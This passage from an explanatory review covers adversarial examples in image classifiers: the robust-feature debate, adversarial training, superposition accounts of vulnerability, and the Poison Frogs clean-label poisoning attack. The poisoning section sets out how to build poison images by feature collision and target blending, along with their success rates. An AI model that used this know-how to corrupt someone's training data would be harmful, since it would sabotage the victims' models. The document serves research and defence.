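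| Attack | Fools f | Transfers to a new network | True classes, after training on the altered set | Shifted classes, after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

These examples fool their own network almost every time, but a new network trained on them learns nothing true about the classes. Some adversarial examples are therefore just faults of a single network. This result is also a problem for the simplest version of Wallace's explanation, because the labels in this set match f's predictions just as well as those in the PGD set. In Nakkiran's version of the PGD experiment, a network trained on the L∞ attack's images learned the visible patterns better than the hidden ones, so the strong preference for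 hidden patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found isn't general.

Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns in the data. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of them have the wrong label. A linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, but a ResNet-18 trained until it memorised the wrong labels failed on almost every test image after changes of 0.01. Stopping the training early gave a robust network.

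Engstrom, Ilyas and their co-authors replied that they had never meant to attribute every adversarial example to useful patterns. They claimed only that some come from such patterns and, if so, repairing faults such as overfitting won't remove them all. The criticisms did not refute this weaker claim, and Nakkiran's results strengthen the link between usefulness and transferability. Later research on superposition offers another interpretation of the same experiments.

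Nakkiran noticed that the experiment also has a consequence for data poisoning. Renaming the classes turns the relabelled set into a clean-label attack, in which every label is correct but every image is altered slightly towards the next class. A network trained on this set should assign images to the class before their true one 43.7% of the time. It would classify cats as birds, for example, although no person could find a wrong label in the training data. However, the attacker would have to alter the whole training set.

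### Other training methods

If non-robust patterns carry real information about images, they should also help networks that learn without labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this with images rebuilt from robust and from ordinary features. They trained networks with labels and with three methods that don't use them: contrastive learning (which gives two altered copies of an image similar features), masked image modelling (which fills in hidden patches) and diffusion (which removes noise). They then trained a linear classifier on each network's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original images.

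On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for images rebuilt from robust features and 0.307 for images rebuilt from ordinary ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust patterns are shortcuts specific to one training method.

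That is a good reason to doubt that these patterns capture anything essential about cats or birds. It doesn't refute Ilyas and colleagues, whose definition requires only that a pattern predict the label. A faint texture could predict the label on new photographs and still be useless for filling in a missing patch.

Li and colleagues also attacked networks trained on the robust set with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. In one test with an L∞ budget of 4/255, a network trained with labels was 12.37% accurate under AutoAttack, compared with 14.35% under PGD. After contrastive learning on a robust set, accuracy was 0.23%. The 48.20% accuracy from 2019 was for a small L2 budget, and that robustness hardly extends to other attacks and training methods.

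### How adversarial training changes the features

Adversarial training replaces the usual goal of a low average loss with a low worst-case loss:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights. Nobody can find the exact maximum for a deep network, so the usual method approximates it. For each batch of images, PGD searches for the most damaging changes to the current network, and the weights are then adjusted to reduce the loss on the altered images. Ilyas and colleagues used seven PGD steps per batch. Each step needs its own gradient, so training takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual.

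They also analysed a case simple enough to solve. Two classes form bell-shaped clouds with opposite centres, μ and −μ, and the best ordinary classifier gives coordinate i the weight μᵢ/σᵢ², where σᵢ² is the variance. Adversarial training, in a slightly simplified version of the problem, finds the same centres but replaces each variance with a larger one:

σᵢ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σᵢ²/λ + σᵢ⁴/4)

Larger budgets correspond to smaller values of λ. Suppose the centre is at (1, 0.1) and the variances are 1 and 0.01. Both coordinates are equally predictive, but an attacker can reverse the second with a much smaller change. With the ordinary weights of 1 and 10, the classifier is right 92% of the time, and an L2 change of 0.20 can move the centre of one class across the boundary. With λ = 2, the weights become 0.54 and 0.17. The attacker then needs a change of 0.98, but accuracy falls to 85% because the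 classifier makes little use of the second coordinate, which does predict the class.

Adversarial training also makes images with matching features look more alike. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered one photograph until its penultimate-layer features matched those of a second, with no limit on the pixel changes. The result usually still looked like the first photograph when they used an ordinary ResNet-50, but it looked like the second when they used an adversarially trained one, whichever photograph they started from. The adversarially trained network also reproduced the target when they started from random noise, and when the target showed something outside the training classes.

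When the researchers limited the pixel changes, as in the Toronto attack, the adversarially trained network's features stayed far from the target until the limit was much larger than the ε used in training. The size of the limit matters because training directly guards only against small changes to each training image. Even under a tight limit, where the features matched poorly, traces of the second photograph appeared in the first.

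Individual features also became easier to interpret. Increasing one coordinate of the robust network's feature vector added stripes or red limbs to a photograph, whereas in an ordinary network it usually produced meaningless patterns. Engstrom and colleagues call the robust features "approximately invertible". Different images can still have identical features, but the ones the search finds tend to look alike. The evidence is mostly sample pictures, though Feather and colleagues' tests of metamers on human viewers also support this.

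### Accuracy and robustness in 2026

Papers on robust networks seldom report how accurate the same design would be with ordinary training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) made that comparison for the 186 networks on RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack. The table gives the most robust network on each test as of July 2026. The last column gives the average loss of ordinary accuracy across the networks for which Bunzel found an ordinarily trained network of exactly the same design.

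| Images and budget | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Average loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 |

All four leaders date from 2024, the most recent year in the ranking. The order at the top is less certain than the scores' precision implies, because *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different network first on CIFAR-10. The scores are also upper limits on true robustness, because a better attack could lower them.

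Smaller networks are improving. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds features from an image generator to training that already uses the generator's synthetic pictures. This raised a medium-sized network's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.44% to 93.17% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 67.31% to 67.86%.

Some of the lost accuracy may be recoverable. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) attributes part of the loss to certain patterns being hard to learn during adversarial training, and reports that better-designed labels improve accuracy on both clean and adversarial images. Ilyas and colleagues likewise describe a simple dataset on which ordinary training produces a fragile classifier, even though a perfectly accurate and robust one exists. Training with a larger ε is risky because the network may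 ignore changes that alter the class.

Robust networks also remain far from human perception. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and changed it until a network assigned a given class at least 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied along about 10. If a class fills nearly the whole input space, a small change to any image is enough to reach it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional classes were more robust, but even the most robust network's classes had far more dimensions than real photographs. The measure partly reflects the random starting points, and the correlation doesn't establish whether lower dimensionality causes robustness or the reverse. The finding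 is also compatible with the 2019 account, since it describes how close the classes lie to images without explaining why training puts them there.

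## More features than dimensions: the superposition experiments of 2025 and 2026

Ilyas and colleagues traced many adversarial examples to fragile patterns in the training images. Another explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more feature directions than it has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Activating one feature then slightly changes the readings of others. Researchers call this *interference*, and an attacker can add up many of these small changes.

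### How features share a layer

Two features can share one dimension if they rarely occur together. Suppose a unit holds h = f₁ − f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are never negative. When only f₁ is present, max(0, h) gives f₁ and max(0, −h) gives 0. When only f₂ is present, they give 0 and f₂. If both are present at equal strength, they cancel and both readings are 0, so the method works only for sparse features (those that are usually zero). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports that as features become sparser, a readout with ReLU recovers almost all the variation in both, while a linear readout always misses at least half.

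With more dimensions, directions can overlap partially. If feature j has the value fⱼ and a direction dⱼ of length 1, the layer holds h = Σⱼ fⱼdⱼ. Reading a target feature t along its own direction gives

dₜ · h = fₜ + Σ over j ≠ t of fⱼ (dₜ · dⱼ)

The last sum is the interference. Suppose 100 other directions each overlap the target direction by 0.1. An ordinary image might activate two of those features at strength 1, which adds 0.2 to the target's reading. The network can remove this by subtracting 0.2 before the ReLU. An attacker who raises all 100 features by 0.05 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, which exceeds the threshold even though the target feature hasn't changed. Raising only the target by 0.05 would add 0.05, a tenth as much. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear explanation, applied to features instead of pixels.

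The factor of ten depends on the norm. The 100 small changes have an L2 size of √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5, and changing the target alone by 0.5 would also add 0.5. If the attacker is limited to that L2 size, the best attack combines the two approaches and adds 0.5 × √(1 + 100 × 0.1²), or about 0.71, which is 41% more than would be possible without any overlap.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress a list of artificial features x and then reconstruct it:

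x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. With attacks limited to a tenth of the average input norm, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. It closely tracked the number of features per dimension, which the researchers estimated by adding up the squared weights in W and dividing by m, the number of dimensions.

Geometry gives a reason to expect this. Suppose n features are represented by vectors of length 1 in m dimensions. For each feature, the squares of its overlaps with all n features, including its overlap of 1 with itself, add up to a sum, and the average of these sums is at least n/m. If the ReLU is ignored, the best L2 attack on a feature multiplies the squared error in its reading by exactly that feature's sum, compared with a network without overlaps. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the average factor is at least 5.

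Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in real networks.

### Cause and effect in toy models

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) made the much stronger claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. They used the same kind of toy model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. They trained 30 networks across this range and attacked each by adding a little noise and taking one gradient step, with an L2 budget of 10% of the average input norm.

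The networks with more superposition were more vulnerable. The exception was a dip around the point where features pair up in opposite directions, as in the one-dimensional example above, which Gorton and Lewis can't yet explain. When they used the 2022 attack instead, vulnerability and features per dimension had a correlation of about 0.99. (Their printed formula divides by the number of features, not the number of dimensions. This looks like a slip, because the result could then hardly exceed 1, and they treat values above 1 as proof of superposition.)

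Making features rarer also changes the inputs used to test the network, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this bias should work against their result, because with fewer active features, an attack has fewer active ReLUs to exploit.

Their reverse experiment has less of this problem, because it compares networks trained on equally sparse features. Adversarial training, with half of the loss coming from attacked inputs, reduced the number of features per dimension. In the pair they examined most closely, the average overlap was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the directions must matter too, not only their number.

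Elhage and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training in 2022 and found that it reduced superposition, although eliminating it took attacks as large as 80% of the input norm. Their result predates the work of Gorton and Lewis, who believed they were the first to show that robustness affects superposition.

### Indirect evidence from robust ResNets

Nobody has a complete list of a real network's features to count, so Gorton and Lewis used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that learn to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had eight times as many entries as the layer had dimensions. They trained autoencoders on the activations of four public ImageNet networks, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. When limited to 8, 16 or 32 entries at a time, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations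 of the more robust networks more accurately.

Superposition should make reconstruction harder, because the dictionary has more features to cover. But reconstruction can improve for other reasons. If a layer's activations varied along only eight directions, all at right angles, a dictionary with eight entries could reproduce them perfectly. Eight entries would do worse on an ordinary network with 16 such directions, even though neither network had any superposition. Adversarial training might also make a network drop fragile patterns, as the 2019 account predicts, and leave fewer features to store. The fall in superposition would then be a by-product of robustness and not its cause. Gorton and Lewis rescaled each network's activations, which removes differences in scale but doesn't rule out these possibilities. They wrote that they had no hypothesis for another cause, while Shi and colleagues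 consider the untested alternatives a limit on the evidence.

Gorton and Lewis also describe their networks inconsistently. They call them ResNet-18s but give the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048. A ResNet-18 has stages of 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows. The stated widths match ResNet-50, whose blocks end in a layer four times as wide, according to the architecture table in *Biologically inspired deep residual networks for computer vision applications* (2022). Either the widths or the name must be wrong. The comparison between ordinary and robust networks holds either way if all four networks had the same design, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which one was used.

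Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary entries each image activated. In the last stage, ordinary images activated 126 on average and images altered with PGD activated 351. This fits the idea that attacks push many overlapping features at once. However, images altered with the one-step gradient sign method activated only 128. Unusual activations might also take more entries to describe, whether or not interference produced them.

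A different measure gave a different answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also trained sparse autoencoders, but looked at how evenly the activity was spread over the dictionary. If pᵢ is the share of the total activation that goes to entry i, the number of effective features is

F = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

Four entries with equal shares give F = 4. If one entry has 97% of the activation and three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

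Adversarial training can raise or lower F, which suggests that robustness does not require less superposition. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it reduced F by up to 50% in the early layers but increased it up to fourfold in the deep ones. Among smaller networks, F tended to rise in wide networks trained on easy tasks and fall in narrow networks trained on hard ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity can add features for defence, while one without it has to give some up.

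These results contradict the simple prediction, but they don't refute Gorton and Lewis's toy experiments. F can rise because activity spreads more evenly over the same features, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using F only for comparisons, since the count changes with the autoencoder's settings. At most, the two studies show that whether robustness increases or reduces superposition in a real network can't be determined with current autoencoder measures.

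### The best attack on a compressed classifier

The researchers behind *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of this measurement problem by studying the directions of classes, which anyone can read from a classifier's weights. (The paper appeared at the ICML conference; its earlier title was *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*.)

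In their toy task, the input is a list of numbers divided into k blocks, one for each class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest total. A linear map E compresses the input x to m dimensions, and the score for class c is w_c · Ex. An attacker wants to turn class s into class t with a change δ whose L2 size is at most ε. The gap between the two scores then changes by

(wₜ − wₛ) · Eδ = g · δ, where g = Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

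For a given length of δ, this product is largest when δ points in the same direction as g. The best change is therefore

δ* = ε g / ‖g‖₂

and it moves the gap by ε‖g‖₂.

Each coordinate of g is the dot product of wₜ − wₛ and the direction in which the layer stores that input coordinate. In the trained networks, the layer stored the evidence for each class c along nearly the same direction, w_c, that the classifier used to read it. The attack therefore changes the evidence for class c in proportion to w_c · (wₜ − wₛ). If the class directions are all at right angles to each other, this change is zero for every class except s and t.

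In two dimensions, the directions of three classes can't all be at right angles to each other. Suppose each class has one input coordinate, class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1), and an attacker wants to turn class 1 into class 2. The table uses two arrangements from the paper, with the case of no compression added for comparison.

| Direction of class 3 | g for classes 1, 2 and 3 | Length of g |
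|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2 | −1, 1, 0 | 1.41 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | −1, 1, −1.41 | 2 |
| A third dimension of its own | −1, 1, 0 | 1.41 |

In the second row, the attacker's largest change is to the evidence for class 3, which is neither the true class nor the target. With the same budget, the attacker moves the gap 41% further than without compression. In the first row, class 3 overlaps classes 1 and 2 equally, so changing the evidence for it has no net effect on the gap. Both rows compress three classes into two dimensions, so the number of features per dimension can't fully predict vulnerability.

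The attacks that PGD found by search were close in direction to δ*, the attack given by the formula. Their cosine similarity to δ*, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, it was about 0.

This match is weaker evidence than it seems. In a linear network, g is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so a gradient-based attack must resemble it whether or not the class directions overlap. Shi and colleagues also note that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

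### Removing the compression

Changing the amount of compression is a better test. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the networks learned directions at right angles to each other, and Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts. An attack succeeds only if it changes the prediction but not the correct answer. When the directions don't overlap, the scores follow the totals in the blocks, so an attacker can't change the prediction without changing which total is largest.

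The next table gives accuracy under attacks with an L2 budget of 0.2 as the researchers fit more classes into layers of two and five dimensions.

| Layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes alone doesn't explain the decline, because the network was much harder to attack with ten classes in five dimensions than with six classes in two. With one class per dimension, accuracy was below 100% despite the 1,000 failed attacks, probably because this measure also counts mistakes the network made before the attack and changes that altered the correct answer. An independent replication in 2026 found the same downward trend, although individual figures differed by up to 19 percentage points.

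So compression can create adversarial examples in a network that would otherwise have none. But this result depends on a task in which each input coordinate is evidence for a single class, which isn't true of pixels. Pixels have to pass through many layers before anything in the network corresponds to a cat.

### Why attacks transfer

The formula also suggests when an attack will transfer. The attack's coordinates depend only on overlaps between directions, and any rotation Q preserves those overlaps, since (Qv) · (Qw) = v · w. Two networks whose arrangements of directions differ only by a rotation therefore have the same best attacks, even if none of their individual activations agree.

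Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which classes tended to be active together in the training data, then trying attacks from one network on another trained separately. They used 45 pairs of networks in each condition.

| Training data | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| Classes independent | 5% |
| Classes coupled in pairs | 33% |
| Classes in a circle, with neighbours often active together | 98% |

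Each network arranges independent classes differently, because any arrangement works as long as the network can tell the classes apart. The circle fixes the order of the classes, and nearly every network learns that order.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks transfer between networks because the networks learn the same fragile patterns. In the geometric account, the networks also have to store those patterns in similar arrangements. The same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the others and fragile in one that doesn't.

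This gives another way to interpret the relabelled-image experiment, in which a network learned to recognise cats from altered pictures of birds. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations contain interfering combinations of useful features. More specifically, the formula for δ* implies that part of the best change is real evidence for the target class, and the rest is evidence for other classes that happen to overlap with it. A new network could learn about cats from the first part, but the rest would help only if the classes overlapped in the same way in that network. This may be why a new network learned nothing true from Nakkiran's attacks, which were built to leave ten other networks unaffected. The interpretation is plausible, but neither superposition paper tested it on the relabelled images.

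### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in real classifiers, mostly vision transformers, by adding a narrow layer of m dimensions just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared two lists with one number per class, leaving out the true class and the target because the lists would agree on those automatically. One list gives the overlaps w_c · (wₜ − wₛ), calculated from the classifier's weights alone. The other uses the gradient of each class's score to estimate how much the pixel change changed that score.

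If interference shapes the attack, the lists should match. For example, an attack that changed the predicted class from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps. The table gives the average correlation on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, for attacks with an L∞ budget of 2/255. The ResNet-50 figures come from a replication in the paper's appendix.

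| Dimensions | Transformer: correlation | Transformer: ordinary accuracy | ResNet-50: correlation | ResNet-50: ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% | 0.80 | 94.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% | 0.69 | 96.6% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% | 0.46 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% | 0.33 | 97.2% |

The ResNet-50 results are more convincing than the transformer results. Compression badly damaged the transformer's accuracy, so its high correlations might have been caused by the classifier failing. The ResNet-50 lost less than three points of accuracy and showed the same trend. On CIFAR-100, its correlation fell from 0.38 with 20 dimensions to 0.15 with 100.

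Some of the correlation at the narrow end follows from the small number of dimensions. The scores are linear in the narrow layer's features, so the second list is w_c · u, where u is the direction in which the attack pushes those features. In two dimensions, a successful attack must push them roughly from the true class towards the target, so the two lists can't differ much. In ten dimensions, many more directions lead to the target.

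More seriously, widening the layer didn't protect the transformer. Its accuracy under attack was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, although most of the overlap between class directions had gone. In the toy task, by contrast, removing the compression had removed the vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues use the transformer's figures to argue that compression doesn't merely make the network worse at everything, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% along with ordinary accuracy. But the same figures mean that overlap can't be the main reason the widest network was so easy to fool.

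Most classifiers have no such narrow layer. AlexNet has 4,096 penultimate features for 1,000 classes, so its class directions could all be at right angles. Overlaps can still arise, because a network may use only a few of its dimensions. When the researchers trained transformers with 384 dimensions and no narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

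The evidence on transfer between image classifiers is also mixed. Transformers trained separately on CIFAR-10 developed very similar overlaps, with a correlation of 0.99 between networks for two dimensions and 0.80 for ten. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, ended up close together. But when training started from a transformer already trained on 14 million images, accuracy was near 100%, the classes spread out almost evenly, and their order varied at random from one training run to the next. If attacks transfer because networks share the same arrangement of classes, attacks that rely on class overlaps should transfer less well between these pretrained networks.

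Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and their evidence supports only that claim. Superposition in earlier layers might account for the attacks that class overlaps don't explain. Testing this requires finding the hidden feature directions, which the team has begun to look for with sparse autoencoders in a CLIP encoder. Replacing one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction raised accuracy on successfully attacked images from 0% to at most 11%, so the reconstructions keep most of whatever makes the attacks work.

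## One poisoned training image: the Poison Frogs attack

Nakkiran's proposal for poisoning a network with correctly labelled images requires altering the whole training set. A year earlier, *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) had shown that altering one training image can be enough to make a network misclassify one specific test image.

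The attacker never alters that test image, which matters when someone else controls the input, as with a face at a staffed security desk or a competitor's email that a retailer wants a spam filter to block. The attacker can post the poisoned image on the web and wait for a program that gathers training data to collect it. The attacker needs the network that turns images into features, but not the rest of the training data.

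### A frog with an aeroplane's features

Suppose an attacker wants a network to call a particular photograph of an aeroplane a frog. The aeroplane is the target image t, and an ordinary photograph of a frog is the base image b. The poison is the image x that solves

minimise ‖f(x) − f(t)‖₂² + β‖x − b‖₂²

The first term pulls the poison's features towards the aeroplane's. The second keeps the poison's pixels close to the frog's, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The result is a feature collision. Sabour and colleagues used the same feature term at test time, but with a fixed limit on how much each pixel could change instead of a penalty.

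The search starts from the base image and alternates two steps:

x̂ = x − λ∇ₓ‖f(x) − f(t)‖₂²

new x = (x̂ + λβb) / (1 + λβ)

The first step, of size λ, changes the pixels to bring the image's features closer to the target's. The second takes a weighted average of the result and the base image. If λβ = 0.1, this moves every pixel value one eleventh of the way back to the base.

Anyone who labels the poison sees a frog and correctly writes "frog". But the classifier receives only the features, which are those of an aeroplane, so in feature space the poison is a mislabelled aeroplane almost on top of the target. The label "aeroplane" would do no harm, because the network already classifies the poison that way and training would have nothing to correct. An attacker who controlled the labels could simply add the target itself, labelled "frog". The feature collision has nearly the same effect,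 but with a label that a person checking the image would accept.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has two features, f₁ and f₂, and a positive score means "aeroplane". Before the attack, the score is f₁. The victim adds the poison to the training set and retrains the classifier, which learns the score f₁ − 4f₂.

| Image | Features | Training label | Score f₁ | Score f₁ − 4f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
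| Ordinary frogs | (−2, 0) | frog | −2, frog | −2, frog |
| Ordinary aeroplanes | (2, 0) | aeroplane | 2, aeroplane | 2, aeroplane |
| Poison | (2, 0.9) | frog | 2, aeroplane | −1.6, frog |
| Target | (2, 1) | not in the training set | 2, aeroplane | −2, frog |

The old score misclassifies the poison. The new score fits every training point and gives ordinary images the same scores as before, because their second feature is 0, but it classifies the target as a frog.

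In this example, every linear score that fits the training data misclassifies the target. The ordinary aeroplanes, the poison and the target lie on a straight line in that order, and a linear score changes at a constant rate along a line. If the score falls from positive at the aeroplanes to negative at the poison, it must be even more negative at the target.

A poison just beyond the target, at (2, 1.1), doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds. The score f₁ − 1.9f₂ is −0.09 for the poison and 0.1 for the target, so it fits the training data and still classifies the target correctly. But training usually keeps pushing scores away from zero, and the two images are too close together for their scores to differ much. If the weight on f₂ changes until the poison's score is −1, the target's score is −0.73.

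The victim's other data can also block the attack. Suppose the training set contains one more correctly labelled aeroplane, at (2, 1.1). The original poison at (2, 0.9) now lies between two aeroplanes, and no linear score can be positive at both ends of a line segment and negative in the middle. The classifier can't fit the poison without misclassifying an aeroplane.

### One poison against InceptionV3

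Shafahi and colleagues first tested the attack on transfer learning. They took InceptionV3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, froze every layer except the last, and trained a new classifier to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. They targeted each of the 1,099 test photographs in turn. For each target, they made one poison image, added it to the training set and retrained the classifier from scratch.

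The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, and the classifier's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Accuracy on the test set fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, and never by more than 0.4, so a victim who checked only overall accuracy would probably not notice the attack. The success rate was also 100% when each pixel value could change by at most 2 out of 255.

Retraining turned the boundary between dogs and fish by an average of 23 degrees, measured as the angle between the old and new weight vectors. Most of the turn happened in the first pass through the data. Accuracy hardly changed despite this large turn, and the worked example suggests how that can happen. In that example, the boundary turned by 76 degrees without affecting any ordinary image, because ordinary images didn't vary in the second feature. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box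 Predictions via Influence Functions*, had made a similar observation about an earlier attack on the same task. That attack changed a training image in a direction where the data varied little, and the classifier overfitted in that direction.

The perfect success rate also depended on the number of training images. The classifier had 2,048 weights, one for each feature, and was trained on 1,801 images, including the poison. Each image sets one condition on the weights. If no image's feature vector is a weighted sum of the others, 2,048 weights can satisfy 1,801 conditions whatever the labels are, so the classifier can always fit the poison. Shafahi and colleagues require only that the training set contain no duplicates, which isn't quite enough. With more images than weights, the classifier might be unable to fit the poison. The researchers warn that transfer learning won't generally allow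 a 100% success rate.

Poison Frogs also argues that extra classes can help the attacker, since each class adds another 2,048 weights. But each class also adds another score to get right for every image, so the guarantee still holds only if there are no more images than features. Adding 900 cat images brought the training set to 2,700 clean images, more than the 2,048 features, so the guarantee no longer applied. The attack still worked on all 100 targets tested. A classifier only needs to give the right class the highest score, which is easier than matching an exact value for every image.

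### The earlier 57%

Koh and Liang had attacked the same dog-and-fish task by altering one of the 1,800 training images. Their method estimates how a slight change to a training image would affect the loss on a chosen test image after retraining, then changes the pixels in the direction that raises this loss. It changed the classifier's prediction for 335 (57%) of the 591 test images that the clean classifier got right. With two altered training images, it succeeded on 77%, and with ten, it failed on only one.

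The 57% and 100% figures don't give a fair comparison of the two methods. Koh and Liang kept their changes so small that each altered image was identical to the original after rounding to the usual 256 brightness levels. The Poison Frogs tests allowed larger changes, with a strictest limit of 2 out of 255. Koh and Liang also altered an image already in the training set, while Shafahi and colleagues added a new one.

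Within that limit, the altered images moved in pixel space by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but in InceptionV3's feature space they moved about as far as the corresponding average distance.

### When the victim trains every layer

A single poisoned image stops working when the victim trains the whole network. Shafahi and colleagues showed this by taking a small version of AlexNet already trained on CIFAR-10 and training it for ten more passes over data that included a poisoned frog. At the start, the poison's features overlapped with those of the target aeroplane. By the end, the poison's features were back among those of the other frogs, the target's were still among those of the aeroplanes, and the decision boundary had hardly moved.

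In the two-dimensional example, the network would keep the score f₁ and change its filters so that the poison moved from (2, 0.9) to (−2, 0). The network would then classify the poison as labeled, without affecting the target. The collision had relied on flaws in the early filters that turned a small pixel change into a large feature change, and training on the poison corrected those flaws. This is in effect adversarial training with a single altered image.

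To stop the network from separating the two images, the attacker can put some of the target into the poison. Before the search, Shafahi and colleagues blended each base image with a faint copy of the target:

b′ = 0.3t + 0.7b

For each target, they made 50 poisons this way, each from a different base image. Training now pushed the network to give all 50 frog features, although each contained a trace of the same aeroplane. The network often did this by giving the aeroplane frog features too.

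| What the victim trains | Poisons | The poison's features | The target's features | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the classifier | 1 | Stay beside the target | Stay where they were | Turns by 23 degrees, leaving the target on the wrong side |
| Every layer | 1 | Return to the frogs | Stay among the aeroplanes | Hardly moves, and the attack fails |
| Every layer | 50, with the faint copy | Move to the frogs | Often move to the frogs as well | Hardly moves |

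The attack works by turning the decision boundary when the feature extractor is frozen, but with end-to-end training it moves the target's features across a nearly fixed boundary. In the experiments with 50 poisons, the boundary turned by only fractions of a degree.

With 50 poisons, or 0.1% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials. Misclassification as a third class did not count as a success. Using more poisons raised the success rate, and blending a fainter copy of the target into them, at 20% opacity, lowered it.

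The success rate also depends on the target. Attacks meant to make the network classify an aeroplane as a frog succeeded 53% of the time on random targets and 70% on the 50 aeroplanes that the network had classified correctly with the least confidence. Such images lie far from other members of their class, so fewer training images constrain how the network classifies them.

Shafahi and colleagues left out parts of the method one at a time to find out which were necessary. The attack failed when all 50 poisons came from the same frog, when they skipped the search for matching features, and when they left out the faint copy of the target. They show this for only one target aeroplane, so it is weak evidence about how much each part contributes in general.

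### How clean the poisons look

Adding the faint copy changes pixels far more than the transfer-learning attack does. Where the aeroplane has a white pixel and the frog a black one, a 30% blend changes the frog's pixel value by 76 out of 255. Shafahi and colleagues say that people often can't recognise a 30% copy in such small pictures, but they acknowledge that the poisoned frogs, which looked worse than the poisoned dogs, don't always look clean.

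Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues were more critical in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020). When they reproduced the attack, one of their examples was a cat too distorted to recognise. A person might label such an image as something else or throw it out, but the attack depends on it being labelled as a cat.

However, people are poor at spotting poisons in general. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected poisons from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of those with altered pixels and correct labels.

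### Hidden triggers

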